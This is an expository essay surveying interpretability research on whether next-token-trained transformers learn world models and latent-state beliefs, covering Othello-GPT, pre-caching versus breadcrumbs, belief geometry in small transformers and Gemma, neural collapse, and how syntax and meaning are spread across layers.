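Legal predictions are weaker evidence of a world model than they seem. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) illustrates this with a variant of Connect Four that has seven columns, each holding 1,000 discs. Players may drop a disc into any column that isn't full. A model that gives every column a probability of one in seven, whatever moves came before, will suggest a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

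They therefore test longer continuations. A model should allow the same continuations after two openings that lead to the same board, and different continuations after two that lead to different boards. The Othello-GPT trained on random games scored 0.98 out of 1 on the first measure and at least 0.99 on the second. Another Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues had trained on about 110,000 championship games, scored 0.00 on the first measure. When the researchers replaced 10% of its moves with random legal ones, only 5% of its games stayed legal to the end, compared with 97% for the model trained on random games.

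The score of zero may be a little harsh, because experts don't choose moves at random. How two players reached a position may help predict their next move, even if the board is the same. But this doesn't justify illegal moves after an unusual one. Transformers trained on taxi routes in Manhattan failed in a similar way. One of them found the shortest route 97% of the time, but with random detours at 10% of turns, only 8% of its routes were valid.

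Researchers have interpreted results like these differently. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, took success at Othello as a sign that language models learn the rules of a system rather than just memorising patterns. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, were more doubtful. They gave networks pre-trained on Othello a hundred examples of a new task, in which each board had an arbitrary label of 0 or 1. A network that relies on the board state should give the same label to any two move sequences that produce the same board.

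Pre-training did not make the transformer better at treating equal boards alike or at separating different ones. The pre-trained transformer scored 0.703 on the first measure and 0.624 on the second, compared with 0.708 and 0.843 for an untrained transformer. The pre-trained networks tended to treat different boards alike when they had the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board with exactly the same legal moves as the correct one.

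However, further tests in the same paper show that the networks had learned more about the board than its legal moves. After fine-tuning, the pre-trained transformer correctly identified whether black or white had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the transformer without pre-training. The disc count doesn't determine the legal moves, so the pre-trained transformer must have learned something else that helps with this task.

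### Squares that don't matter yet

The gradient decomposition explains why a network would learn the whole board but learn parts of it badly. Rofin and colleagues trained a smaller Othello model and sorted the occupied squares by whether flipping the disc there would change the set of legal next moves. Linear probes recovered the squares that mattered better than the ones that didn't, and the gap grew in deeper layers. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the influence of each route, where a positive number means that the route helped to form the feature:

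| Route | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For squares irrelevant to the current move, direct learning has no detectable influence. The network learns them anyway, because a disc that doesn't affect this move may affect a later one (pre-caching), and because the parameters that track relevant discs also track the others (circuit sharing). Circuit sharing seems to contribute more than pre-caching. These results come from a single training run and cover only 16 central squares at every fourth turn, so the exact proportions may not hold in general.

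This rebuts the strong form of the claim, at least for small networks. A disc's colour appears nowhere in the transcript and depends on the rules, so it isn't surface information. Othello-GPT, trained only on next-token prediction, represents disc colour and uses it to choose moves. The board is also a simple example of the hidden state that a latent-state belief is about, although the moves determine it completely, leaving no uncertainty. The loss rewards accuracy only in the details of the board that affect a current or later prediction, so the network may represent the rest less accurately.

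### Grammar survives without pre-caching

Unlike a board game, language has no known state to probe for, so Rofin and colleagues chose features they could label automatically. They trained four-layer transformers on 64-token extracts from simple children's stories written by GPT-4. They then probed for the ten most common parts of speech (such as noun and verb), the ten most common grammatical relations (such as subject and object), and each token's position in the original story.

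Myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, which more than doubles the perplexity, from about 13 to 27. Yet probes for grammar did about as well on the myopic models as on the ordinary ones. In the ordinary models, direct learning influenced the grammatical features more than pre-caching did at every layer. But pre-caching had more influence than direct learning on the feature for position in the story in the two middle layers.

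So the training signal from the very next token is enough to teach simple grammar, and the models must need pre-caching for something else. This fits the intuition behind the surface view better than the Othello results do, since the most immediate signal teaches grammar most reliably. But direct learning can reward more than syntax. When the next token depends on a fact about chemistry, as in the example of the line break before "aluminum", direct learning rewards knowing that fact. Rofin and colleagues also tested only one non-grammatical feature, position in a story, which has little to do with meaning.

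### Features with delayed effects in Gemma 2

Retraining a large language model to trace its gradients would cost too much, so for Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google with about two billion parameters, Rofin and colleagues used a substitute. They took features from a sparse autoencoder at layer 15, deleted each feature at a token where it was highly active, and measured how far the model's predictions moved at each of the following positions. If $d_j$ is the change in the prediction of token $j$, the ratio of later to immediate influence is

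$$Q(w) = \frac{\sum_{j>i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

For example, if deleting a feature shifts the prediction of the next token by 0.02 and later predictions by a total of 0.06, $Q$ is 3. They show that $Q$ approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence near the end of training, assuming the model fits its data perfectly. $Q$ doesn't measure how the feature arose earlier in training.

After dropping features with little effect on anything, they had 14,565 left. The features at both extremes mostly concerned code or the formal structure of text:

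| Feature, by its automatic description | $Q$ |
|---|---|
| HTML or CSS code that refers to scripts and stylesheets | 0.002 |
| The article "An" | 0.011 |
| Legal and political events or controversies | 0.560 |
| Poverty and marginalised communities | 0.663 |
| Colons or punctuation marks | 757 |
| Software usage rights and licensing | 1,854 |
| Programming terms for class and method definitions | 13,711 |

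This makes sense for code, where the start of a class definition may barely affect the next token but has consequences many tokens later, when the programmer has to close a bracket or name a method. Dividing by a tiny immediate effect also inflates the ratio, so a value of 13,711 needn't mean that the feature has an enormous effect on later text.

$Q$ varies more among formal features in general, not just in a few extreme cases. A bell curve fitted to the logarithm of $Q$ has a standard deviation of 1.63 for formal features and 1.23 for the others. That means about two-thirds of formal features lie within a factor of 5.1 of the middle value, compared with a factor of 3.4 for the rest. A language model sorted the features into the two groups using descriptions written by another model, so some of the labels are probably wrong. In a separate test, artificially boosting features with a high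 $Q$ made Gemma produce more code and punctuation, which supports the link between high $Q$ and formal features.

A feature with no immediate use may track surface syntax rather than a belief or a plan. In Gemma, the features with the most delayed effects include those for colons and class definitions. Surface structure can span long stretches of text, and the loss rewards a model for keeping track of it.

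### Pre-caching or breadcrumbs?

Researchers had already found that a probe can partly predict tokens several positions ahead from a single activation. Wu and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may prepare features for later tokens, which they call pre-caching, or the features that best predict the next token may also happen to help with later ones, which they call breadcrumbs. For example, a model that has read "The Sun circles the" can use the topic of astronomy to predict "Earth", and the same feature will help it predict "orbit" or "planet" a few words later, even if it hasn't prepared for those words.

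To tell the two apart, they compared ordinary models with myopic ones, which can leave breadcrumbs but can't learn to pre-cache. They began with an artificial task that strongly favours pre-caching. At each position $n$, a small transformer receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch. If the switch is off, the right output is just $x_n$. If it is on, the right output is

$$\sum_{m=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-m})$$

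Computing the sine of the current number doesn't help at that position, but it saves later positions from computing ten sines at once. With the switch on 30% of the time, ordinary training reached a loss of 0.003. Myopic training reached 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 of a model that always answers zero. Probes confirmed that the ordinary network computed each sine in advance, since the function was chosen so that a linear probe couldn't calculate it from the input.

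On real text the difference was much smaller. A model with the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't see earlier tokens scored 5.33. The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context, even though its training gave it no incentive to prepare information for later. This suggests that small models rely mostly on breadcrumbs, features that help predict the next token and also happen to be useful later. But when Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a family of open models called Pythia in both ways, the gap grew with model size across the range they tested, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

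The gap is much smaller for GPT-2 (0.12) than for Rofin and colleagues' story models (0.76), but the two studies use different models and texts, and they block the gradient differently. Before attention can use an earlier activation, the network converts it into a key, which determines how much attention it gets, and a value, which is the information that attention copies. In Wu and colleagues' version, the loss at a later position can still train this conversion. Rofin and colleagues block the gradient after the conversion, so their myopic models also get less training in producing keys and values that are useful to other positions. Some of their larger gap may reflect this reduced training rather than a need to plan ahead.

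In a more direct test, Rofin and colleagues trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five positions beyond the next one from a single Gemma activation, and checked which features the maps relied on. If pre-caching explained look-ahead, the maps should rely more on features with a high $Q$. The correlation between $Q$ and reliance was negative at every distance, so the features that helped most with look-ahead tended to be those with a strong effect on the immediate next token. This is the result we would expect if the breadcrumbs explanation were right, and Rofin and colleagues call it strong evidence that look-ahead doesn't come from implicit planning.

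I would expect that to hold for ordinary prose better than for every task.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that a network's training task affects how far ahead its activations carry information. Activations held information mainly about the next few tokens in networks trained on text from an artificial grammar, but a good deal about much later tokens in those trained on path-finding puzzles. The path-finding result doesn't prove pre-caching, because choosing the first step of a path correctly may require working out the rest, which would make the whole path useful for predicting the next token.

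The Gemma test detects only what a linear map can read, and it covers a single model of modest size. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that pre-caching matters more in larger models. A correlation across thousands of features could also hold even if a few of them carry a plan, such as a rhyme the model chooses before writing the line that ends with it.

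## Does predicting text require beliefs about what produced it?

A model can be ready for later tokens without planning them if it has a good estimate of what is producing the text, such as a recipe writer or a witness under questioning. A latent-state belief is such an estimate, and the theory of optimal prediction explains why the best possible predictor would keep one.

### A machine with two hidden states

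Suppose a machine prints a string of 0s and 1s. It is in either state A or state B, but someone reading the string can't see which. It prints 0 with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.3 in state B. After each token, it switches states with probability 0.1.

A reader who starts with even odds and sees a 0 should lean towards A. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the machine was in A is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 0.727$$

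The machine may have switched since, so the probability that it is now in A is 0.727 × 0.9 + 0.273 × 0.1, or 0.682. The probability that the next token is 0 is therefore 0.682 × 0.8 + 0.318 × 0.3, or 0.641.

Accurate prediction depends on the order of the tokens as well as their counts. The probability that the next token is 0 is 0.502 after "01" but 0.553 after "10", because the latest token reveals more about the current state. A table with an entry for every history would give the right predictions, but it would need over a million entries for strings of 20 tokens. A belief about the current state is a single number that contains everything the past implies about the future.

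Shai and colleagues write the update for any number of hidden states as

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

Here $\eta$ is a row of probabilities, one per state, and $T^{(x)}$ gives the probability of printing token $x$ while moving from each state to each other state. The denominator is the probability of $x$, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. For a 0 from the machine above,

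$$T^{(0)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.72 & 0.08 \\ 0.03 & 0.27 \end{pmatrix}$$

which takes (0.5, 0.5) straight to (0.682, 0.318).

Two histories can give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the one after, so a model that discards the difference will do worse later. A recurrent network carries everything it remembers from token to token in one internal state, and there is a proof that this state must keep all such differences if the network is to predict as well as possible. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication is much less obvious for transformers, which can look back at earlier tokens through attention. A transformer could in principle recompute everything at each position, so we need experiments to find out whether it keeps these differences.

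### A fractal in the residual stream

Shai and colleagues used Mess3, a machine with three hidden states that prints three different tokens. A belief about the three states is a point in a triangle, with each corner representing certainty about one state. Each token maps the triangle of possible beliefs onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself. Repeating this produces a fractal, which gives a very specific prediction about how the activations should be arranged.

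The researchers trained a small transformer on Mess3's output and fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional residual stream to the correct beliefs. The mapped activations formed the fractal. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%, and the pattern disappeared when they shuffled which belief went with which input.

However, beliefs about Mess3's hidden state are closely correlated with next-token predictions, so a probe for the beliefs might be finding the predictions instead. The two-state machine has the same problem, because the probability of a 0 is always $0.3 + 0.5b$, where $b$ is the probability of state A. Shai and colleagues therefore also used a process that repeatedly prints two random bits and then their XOR. The first bit of each triplet doesn't help predict the second, but a predictor needs it to predict the third.

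This process has 36 distinct beliefs, many of which imply the same next-token prediction. Distances between beliefs in the transformer's activations closely matched distances between the correct beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between next-token predictions much less closely ($R^2 = 0.31$). No single layer contained all of these beliefs, so recovering them required combining activations from every layer.

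This is good evidence that small transformers encode latent-state beliefs, but weaker evidence that prediction requires them to be encoded linearly. Rick Goldstein has built a transformer by hand that solves the XOR process perfectly without representing the beliefs that way. Shai and colleagues also didn't test whether the network computes the beliefs by anything like Bayes' rule.

Bayes' rule works through a text one token at a time, but attention handles all the earlier tokens at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found that attention in a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3 starts from the long-run average belief and adds a separate correction for each token, with smaller corrections for more distant ones.

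On the two-state machine, this method would start at 0.5 and add 0.227 for a 0 at the current position, 0.182 for a 0 one step earlier and 0.145 for a 0 two steps earlier. After three 0s the total would be 1.05, which is impossible for a probability, and the correct figure is 0.905. In the trained transformer, the MLP corrected such errors. The activations formed a different fractal after attention and the correct one after the MLP. The network approximates Bayes' rule in a way that suits its architecture.

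### Which hidden states?

A fair coin produces text with the same statistics as a machine with ten hidden states that flips a fair coin in each state. No amount of text would let a predictor distinguish them, and doing so wouldn't improve its predictions. More generally, infinitely many machines can generate any given process. Shai and colleagues expect networks to form beliefs about the states of the smallest one, which may not be the machine that produced the text.

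These beliefs don't have to be probabilities of hidden states. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained ordinary networks on a sequence that no machine with finitely many hidden states can generate. The mathematics of a single qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, describes it compactly. They also used a sequence that no finite quantum system can generate, although a three-dimensional model from a more general theory can.

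For both sequences, a linear map from the activations recovered the compact description. The angles between its states matched the correct ones with an $R^2$ of at least 0.99. For approximations with ordinary hidden states, the $R^2$ was at most 0.56. *What Arranges Features in Activation Space?* (2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, concludes that in general the data determine which features a predictor needs, and the type of process determines how the beliefs are arranged. In the quantum case, an activation still specifies a probability for every possible future, but there is no finite list of hidden states that it could be a belief about.

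Prediction requires a model to distinguish preceding texts that lead to different continuations. This amounts to a belief about what produced the text when the author's real circumstances affect the text. They often do, since a novelist and a textbook author write differently.

Real text also has far more hidden variables than a network has dimensions, so a full belief about all of them wouldn't fit. A network can save dimensions by keeping separate beliefs about independent parts, as Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) show in *Transformers learn factored representations*. They trained transformers on tokens that combined the output of five independent processes, each with a three-dimensional hidden state. A belief about all five together needs $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, but separate beliefs need only $5 \times 2 = 10$. After training, 11 dimensions held 95% of the variation in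 the network's activations, and each process had a nearly separate subspace.

The network still tracked the five beliefs mostly separately when the researchers replaced 20% of the tokens with random ones, even though this noise makes the beliefs depend on each other and tracking them separately is then somewhat less accurate. With more noise, the network started with separate beliefs and added dimensions later. A language model might likewise track a text's topic and its narrator's mood separately, even when one is a clue to the other.

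### A theorem about the last layer

In these experiments the researchers knew the hidden process. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, give a theorem that is meant to cover ordinary language. Let $x$ be the context and let $c_1, c_2, \ldots$ be all the possible combinations of hidden concepts, such as a topic together with a tone. Under their assumptions, the activation $f(x)$ from which the model computes its output satisfies

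$$f(x) \approx A\,[\log p(c_i \mid x)]_i + b$$

where $A$ is a fixed matrix and $b$ a fixed vector. In other words, the activation is a linear function of the log probabilities that an ideal reader would give to the hidden concepts.

The proof compares two formulas for the probability of the next token. In the model, the logarithm of this probability is the dot product of $f(x)$ and a vector for that token, minus a term that is the same for every token. In the world, the probability is the sum over concepts $c$ of $p(\text{token} \mid c)\,p(c \mid x)$. If the model is perfectly trained, the two probabilities are equal. Subtracting one token's log-probability equation from those of other tokens removes the shared term, and with enough tokens we can solve for $f(x)$.

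The theorem needs several assumptions:

- Text and concepts are discrete, and the context affects the next token only through the concepts.
- Training has converged on the true probabilities.
- The model's vectors for different tokens are varied enough for the equations to have a unique solution.
- The context and the next token together leave almost no doubt about the concepts.
- Within the set of tokens used in the proof, swapping one for another barely changes the probabilities of the concepts.

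The fourth assumption is hard to meet. After two 0s in a row, the two-state machine still has a 15% chance of being in B, so the theorem wouldn't guarantee a close approximation even for that machine. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a speaker's intent or tone may not show in the text. The last assumption is also awkward, because it requires certain differences to be small, and $A$ is built from those same differences.

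The first assumption matters most for the surface view. If the context affects the next token only through the concepts, the concepts must include grammar and formatting, such as whether a quotation mark is open. The proof doesn't give meaning priority over syntax, so a model whose last layer mostly tracked grammar could satisfy the theorem if grammar mostly determined the next token.

Liu and colleagues couldn't test the formula directly on language models because nobody knows the true concepts or their probabilities, so they tested one of its consequences. They used 27 sets of word pairs that differ in one two-valued concept, such as gender. In Llama, Pythia and DeepSeek models, the direction between the paired words roughly matched the direction a linear classifier used to tell them apart, but not the directions for other concepts. This fits the theorem, but a model that stored the concepts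 without calibrated probabilities might give the same result.

### Beliefs about phrases within phrases

Sentences are made of phrases that contain smaller phrases, so the hidden states that generate language probably form a hierarchy. The optimal way to predict tokens from such a hierarchy is belief propagation, an algorithm that passes probabilities up and down a tree.

An artificial language might have a top symbol that splits into two symbols, each of which splits into two tokens. A reader has seen "a b c" and wants to predict the fourth token. Only the symbol X produces "a b", so the first symbol must be X. The rules allow either Y or Z after X, with equal chance. Y always begins with "c" and Z does so half the time, so seeing "c" raises the probability of Y to two-thirds. The reader then predicts the fourth token from what Y and Z put after "c", weighted by their probabilities. A third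 symbol, W, also begins with "c" but never follows X, so the reader can rule out its endings, which a table of the tokens that follow "c" would include.

In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built theoretical networks that carry out one step of this algorithm per layer. They compared these with transformers trained on artificial languages with four levels of rules. The languages came in pairs that shared the upper levels but had different rules and symbols lower down, much as a sentence and its translation share a meaning. In both the theoretical and the trained networks, activations for a sentence and its translation were most alike in the middle layers, where the algorithm reaches the shared levels. The comparison is indirect, and for some training data the transformers seemed to use a shortcut that skips most of the downward steps.

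With too little data, transformers learn the rules only up to a certain level, starting from those nearest the tokens. Doshi and colleagues reproduced this by removing the higher rules from their theoretical networks. These networks' internal states for translations had little in common until the learned rules extended into the shared levels. In the trained transformers, similarity likewise rose as the training set grew, and it was weaker when one of the two languages made up only a small part of the data.

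This supports the weak form of the claim where data are scarce. A model learns the rules closest to the surface of the text first, and for a rare language or a specialised subject, those may be most of what it learns. The claim poorly describes how a large model handles ordinary English, because the model has seen an enormous amount of it.

Doshi and colleagues also trained linear probes to read a shared symbol from sentences in one language, then tested them on the other. When the network's training data had no mixed-language sentences, the probes transferred poorly regardless of how much data there was, even though the activations for the two languages had a similar geometry. A probe's failure on new wording therefore doesn't prove that the network lacks a common representation.

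### Looking for beliefs in language models

Checking for latent-state beliefs is much harder in real text, because researchers don't know what the correct beliefs are. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, avoided the problem by giving Llama 3.2 1B long lists of random numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions had the right mean and spread, and its activations lay along smooth curves that corresponded to these two quantities.

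When the mean jumped from 300 to 700, the predicted mean soon followed. The predicted spread widened at first and took about 300 tokens to settle, which is reasonable when it isn't clear what has changed. Moving the activations along the curve changed the predicted mean and roughly preserved the spread, but moving them in a straight line made the spread too large. These edits were to the last layer, which directly determines the output, so they provide little evidence about how earlier layers use the belief.

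Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text closer to prose. Jerpelea had Gemma 2 2B write ordinary text and, at each token, added one of eight unrelated sparse-autoencoder directions to its activations. The eight directions formed a ring, and at each token the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to a neighbour. A new model with 110 million parameters was then trained on the text alone.

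A linear probe on the new model identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer with full access to Gemma. The probe's match with the ideal observer's beliefs had an $R^2$ of 0.49. But a control model scored 0.41 on the same text, even though it couldn't have learned the ring, because its own training text jumped between the eight directions at random. Most of the probe's success must therefore come from recognising how each direction affects the wording. The difference of 0.08 is the best evidence that the model also learned how the hidden state moves. As expected, this difference disappeared in the part of each text before the first move.

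Jerpelea chose the hidden variable and knew what to look for. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma 2 9B for beliefs about hidden variables that no researcher had chosen. Levinson looked for groups of features whose combined activity fills a triangle, or its higher-dimensional equivalent, with a different hidden state at each corner. Five of 13 promising groups passed a test of whether the position inside the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. None of three randomly assembled groups passed.

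All five groups concern grammar (syntactic role, sentence complexity and grammatical person), according to descriptions written by a language model. The group for grammatical person was the only one that also did well when Levinson used it to steer the model's output, scoring 0.419, compared with up to 0.358 for the random groups. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. If it holds up, Gemma has latent-state beliefs, but the easiest ones to find are about syntax, so a syntactic feature can also be a belief.

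### Why meaning can appear early and then vanish

Some theory predicts that next-token training will eventually erase relations of meaning from the last layer. Long contexts almost never repeat, so nearly every context in the training data has exactly one next token, which researchers call one-hot supervision. In image classification, long training on one-hot labels leads to neural collapse, where all examples with the same label end up at the same point and the points for different labels end up equally far apart. The point for cars, for example, is then as far from the point for trucks as from the point for dogs.

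In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers on three artificial languages with this kind of supervision. In the simplest language, an input might be an identification number, "dark red" and "small circle", and the only correct output would be "red circle". The eight outputs were unrelated as labels, so the supervision never indicated that a red circle is more like a red square than a blue star.

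After about 30 passes through the data, the networks had nevertheless arranged their last-layer activations by shared colour and shape. In some networks, this pattern accounted for almost all the structure. By 10,000 passes, it had mostly faded, and the activations had moved towards equal spacing. Larger networks showed both stages more strongly. In a language with nested phrases, traces of the earlier arrangement remained, especially in narrow networks.

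This probably happens because inputs that share tokens receive similar adjustments at first, so the activations for red things move together. Once the network gets nearly every answer right, it can reduce the loss further only by widening the gap between the right answer and all the others, which equal spacing does best. Zhao and colleagues proved versions of both steps for a much simpler network with activations of fixed length. When the length was not fixed, the network kept the arrangement by colour and shape.

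Large language models probably don't reach full collapse in pre-training, because they see most of their data about once, not 10,000 times. Short contexts do repeat with different continuations, so the supervision isn't purely one-hot. Dimension is also an obstacle, since $K$ equally spaced points need $K - 1$ dimensions. Modern vocabularies have more than 50,000 tokens, while Llama 3.2 1B has 2,048 dimensions. Zhao and colleagues leave open what happens with fresh data.

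A partial version seems more plausible, particularly near the output, where the small networks collapsed most. Their earlier layers could still show the shared attributes. Fine-tuning with many passes over a small dataset would also resemble these experiments more than pre-training does. In such cases, reading the last layer might reveal only which token comes next, even if the network had used a richer state to predict it.

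### Believing that someone is lying

Suppose a witness in a detective story tells the police, "The safe was empty when I got there." A model might estimate from the earlier chapters that the witness is 90% likely to be lying, which would help it predict that the witness will hesitate or change the story under questioning. The witness's intent is a hidden state in the sense used throughout this research, and the 90% estimate is a latent-state belief.

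If a model represents a witness in a story as lying about whether a safe was empty, that representation is about the witness, not the safe. A witness who wrongly thinks the safe was full and says it was empty is lying, but the statement is true. The model may also estimate whether the safe was empty, since a later chapter could settle the matter. That estimate is still about what is true in this story and should change when the story does, whereas a belief of the model's own has to carry over from one context to another.

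Thousands of texts depend on whether the Sun circles the Earth, so one shared representation of the answer would lower the loss on all of them. But training also rewards predicting what people who get the answer wrong will write. The model best predicts an ancient astronomer's next words by treating the false claim as something the astronomer accepts. Optimal prediction therefore requires the model to estimate what each writer thinks, but not to hold either view itself.

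Post-training complicates this because the model then usually produces the assistant's words. An internal estimate of what the assistant accepts as true could function as a belief of the model if the same state guided the model's answers when someone rephrased the question, asked for a story or argued back.

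## How much of what is measured across a model's layers is syntax, and how much is meaning?

The five groups of features that Levinson identified as likely latent-state beliefs in Gemma all concern grammar. This may be because grammar takes up most of the model's activations, or just because grammar is easiest to find with sparse autoencoders, the tool Levinson used. Comparing different ways of measuring a whole layer helps distinguish these explanations.

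### Parse trees in the activations

Linguists often draw a sentence's grammar as a tree in which each word links to the word it depends on. In "The Sun circles the Earth", "Sun" and "Earth" both link to "circles", and each article links to its noun. "Sun" and "Earth" are therefore two links apart, and the two articles are four links apart.

In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced the structural probe, which looks for these distances in a model's activations. If $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the activations at two words and $d_{ij}$ is the number of links between them, the researcher trains a matrix $B$ so that

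$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2 \approx d_{ij}$$

The tree that joins all the words with the shortest total distance is then the probe's guess at the grammar.

Around the same time, other researchers probed BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words instead of predicting the next one. It seemed to process grammar in its earlier layers and meaning in its later ones. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) describes this order as the emerging consensus for language models in general.

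Structural probes recover most links in ordinary sentences, but they make systematic mistakes. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) trained them on layer 16 of Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT-large. Accuracy was almost unaffected by how predictable the words were, so the probes probably weren't just picking up which words tend to follow which. But accuracy fell sharply when linked words were farther apart. With adverbs between a subject and its verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", a distance of three words was enough to lower it by about 0.4. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probe tended to link "are" to "cabinet" as well as to "keys".

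The probe may cause this, because most links in its training sentences join neighbouring words. Alternatively, the models may store grammar in a curved form that a linear probe distorts, or they may represent grammar imperfectly. Diego-Simón and colleagues don't determine which explanation is correct.

Being able to read a syntax tree from a model's internal states also doesn't show how good the model is at grammar. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained syntax probes on 32 models and tested the same models on pairs of sentences like "The mice move" and "The mice moves". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The structural probe's accuracy explained only about 5% of the variation in the models' scores, which was not statistically significant. For some of the hardest pairs, the researchers also checked whether the probe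 had found the crucial link, such as the one between subject and verb. The probe and the model succeeded or failed together only 40–60% of the time. The accuracy of a control probe trained on word meanings correlated strongly with scores on one of the grammar tests, so even a strong correlation for the syntax probes wouldn't have proved much.

### Isolating syntax and meaning by averaging

Acevedo and colleagues recorded activations for about 2,000 short English sentences in DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters. They averaged these activations to estimate each sentence's syntax and meaning, without using parse trees.

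One of their sentences is "We must carefully observe the rules". To estimate its syntax, they averaged the activations of other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech, such as "We can barely see the stars" and "You could neatly arrange the items". These sentences have little meaning in common, so the average should mainly keep the grammar they share. To estimate its meaning, they averaged the activations of its translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish, which share a meaning but differ in wording and often in grammar.

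They then measured how similarly the model represents sentences that share only grammar or only meaning. Each sentence had a grammatical twin with an unrelated meaning, and a paraphrase with different grammar (here, "The rules must be followed with care"). For each sentence, they found its nearest neighbour in the collection and checked how close the neighbour's twin was to the sentence's twin. The score is 1 if the neighbour's twin is always the closest and 0 if there is no relationship. In a collection of 2,000 sentences, a score of 0.7 means that the neighbour's twin is about the 300th closest on average.

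When the researchers concatenated the activations of a sentence's last few tokens, grammatical twins scored above 0.7 at every layer. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the middle ones, with no clear drop until the last layer. So in DeepSeek-V3 meaning appears later than syntax, as in BERT, but the middle layers carry both.

Similarly, in very early training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, the syntax averages accounted for up to about half of the squared length of the activations, while the share due to meaning grew later. This fits Doshi and colleagues' finding that transformers first learn the rules nearest the tokens.

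To find out how separable the two are, Acevedo and colleagues deleted whatever part of each activation lay along the sentence's syntax average or its meaning average. They then tested whether a linear classifier could identify which of 96 grammatical patterns the sentence had, and how often the correct paraphrase was among the three closest to it. The table gives the best result from any layer:

| Deleted from the activation | Pattern identified | Paraphrase found |
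|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| The sentence's meaning average | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| The sentence's syntax average | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Another sentence's meaning average | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Another pattern's syntax average | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Deleting meaning left the grammatical pattern as easy to identify as before, while deleting syntax nearly erased it and made paraphrases slightly easier to find. Two smaller models, Qwen2-7B and Gemma 3 12B, gave similar results.

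The similarity scores don't fully support this, because deleting syntax made them noticeably lower for paraphrases. This suggests that meaning depends partly on syntax. Paraphrase search may have improved simply because the researchers had asked for paraphrases with different grammar, so deleting grammar removes one of the differences between a sentence and its paraphrase.

In the middle layers, the two averages together account for at most about 40% of the squared length of the activations. Syntax has the larger share in the early layers and meaning in the middle ones. The proportions depend on how the researchers combine a sentence's tokens, so there is no single figure for how much of a layer is syntax. Averaging the tokens discards their order and favours meaning, while placing them end to end favours syntax. More than half of the activation lies along neither average and may contain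 factual knowledge, as well as grammar and meaning that simple averages miss.

This method also isolates less than the word "meaning" suggests. Someone could find the paraphrase of a sentence about rules among 2,000 mostly unrelated sentences by topic alone. The task never requires telling "The Sun circles the Earth" from "The Earth circles the Sun", and we would need at least that distinction before looking for a belief about either.

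### Reading a layer as words

The logit lens is another way to examine a layer. It skips the later layers and applies the model's final step, which turns activations into scores for each token, directly to the activation at an early or middle layer. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) used it in *surprisal is Not a Theory* to measure lexicality, their term for the proportion of a layer's top ten guesses that are real English words. They gave 2,398 sentence openings to GPT-2, Pythia-160M and RoBERTa, a relative of BERT.

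The proportion of guesses that were words differed greatly between the three models. In GPT-2, most guesses were words throughout, with a dip just before the last layer. In Pythia, the proportion started near zero and levelled off at a high value around layer 10 of 13. In RoBERTa, it started high, fell in the middle layers, where the guesses were mostly fragments and punctuation, and then rose again.

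One opening passage about Easter Island stops after "suffering from the effects of". Pythia's second layer produced mostly strings of brackets and other symbols, GPT-2's ninth layer produced "the", "this" and "its", and RoBERTa's final layer produced "deforestation", "pollution" and "erosion".

Lexicality mostly measures how closely a layer resembles the model's output format, so GPT-2's higher early scores don't show that its early layers carry more meaning than Pythia's. The measure counts "the" as a word, though it conveys almost no information about a topic such as ecosystems. Pythia's low early scores also probably have a technical cause. GPT-2 and RoBERTa use the same matrix to turn tokens into activations and activations back into tokens, while Pythia uses two different ones. Pythia's early activations may therefore contain plenty of information about words in a form that the output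 matrix can't decode.

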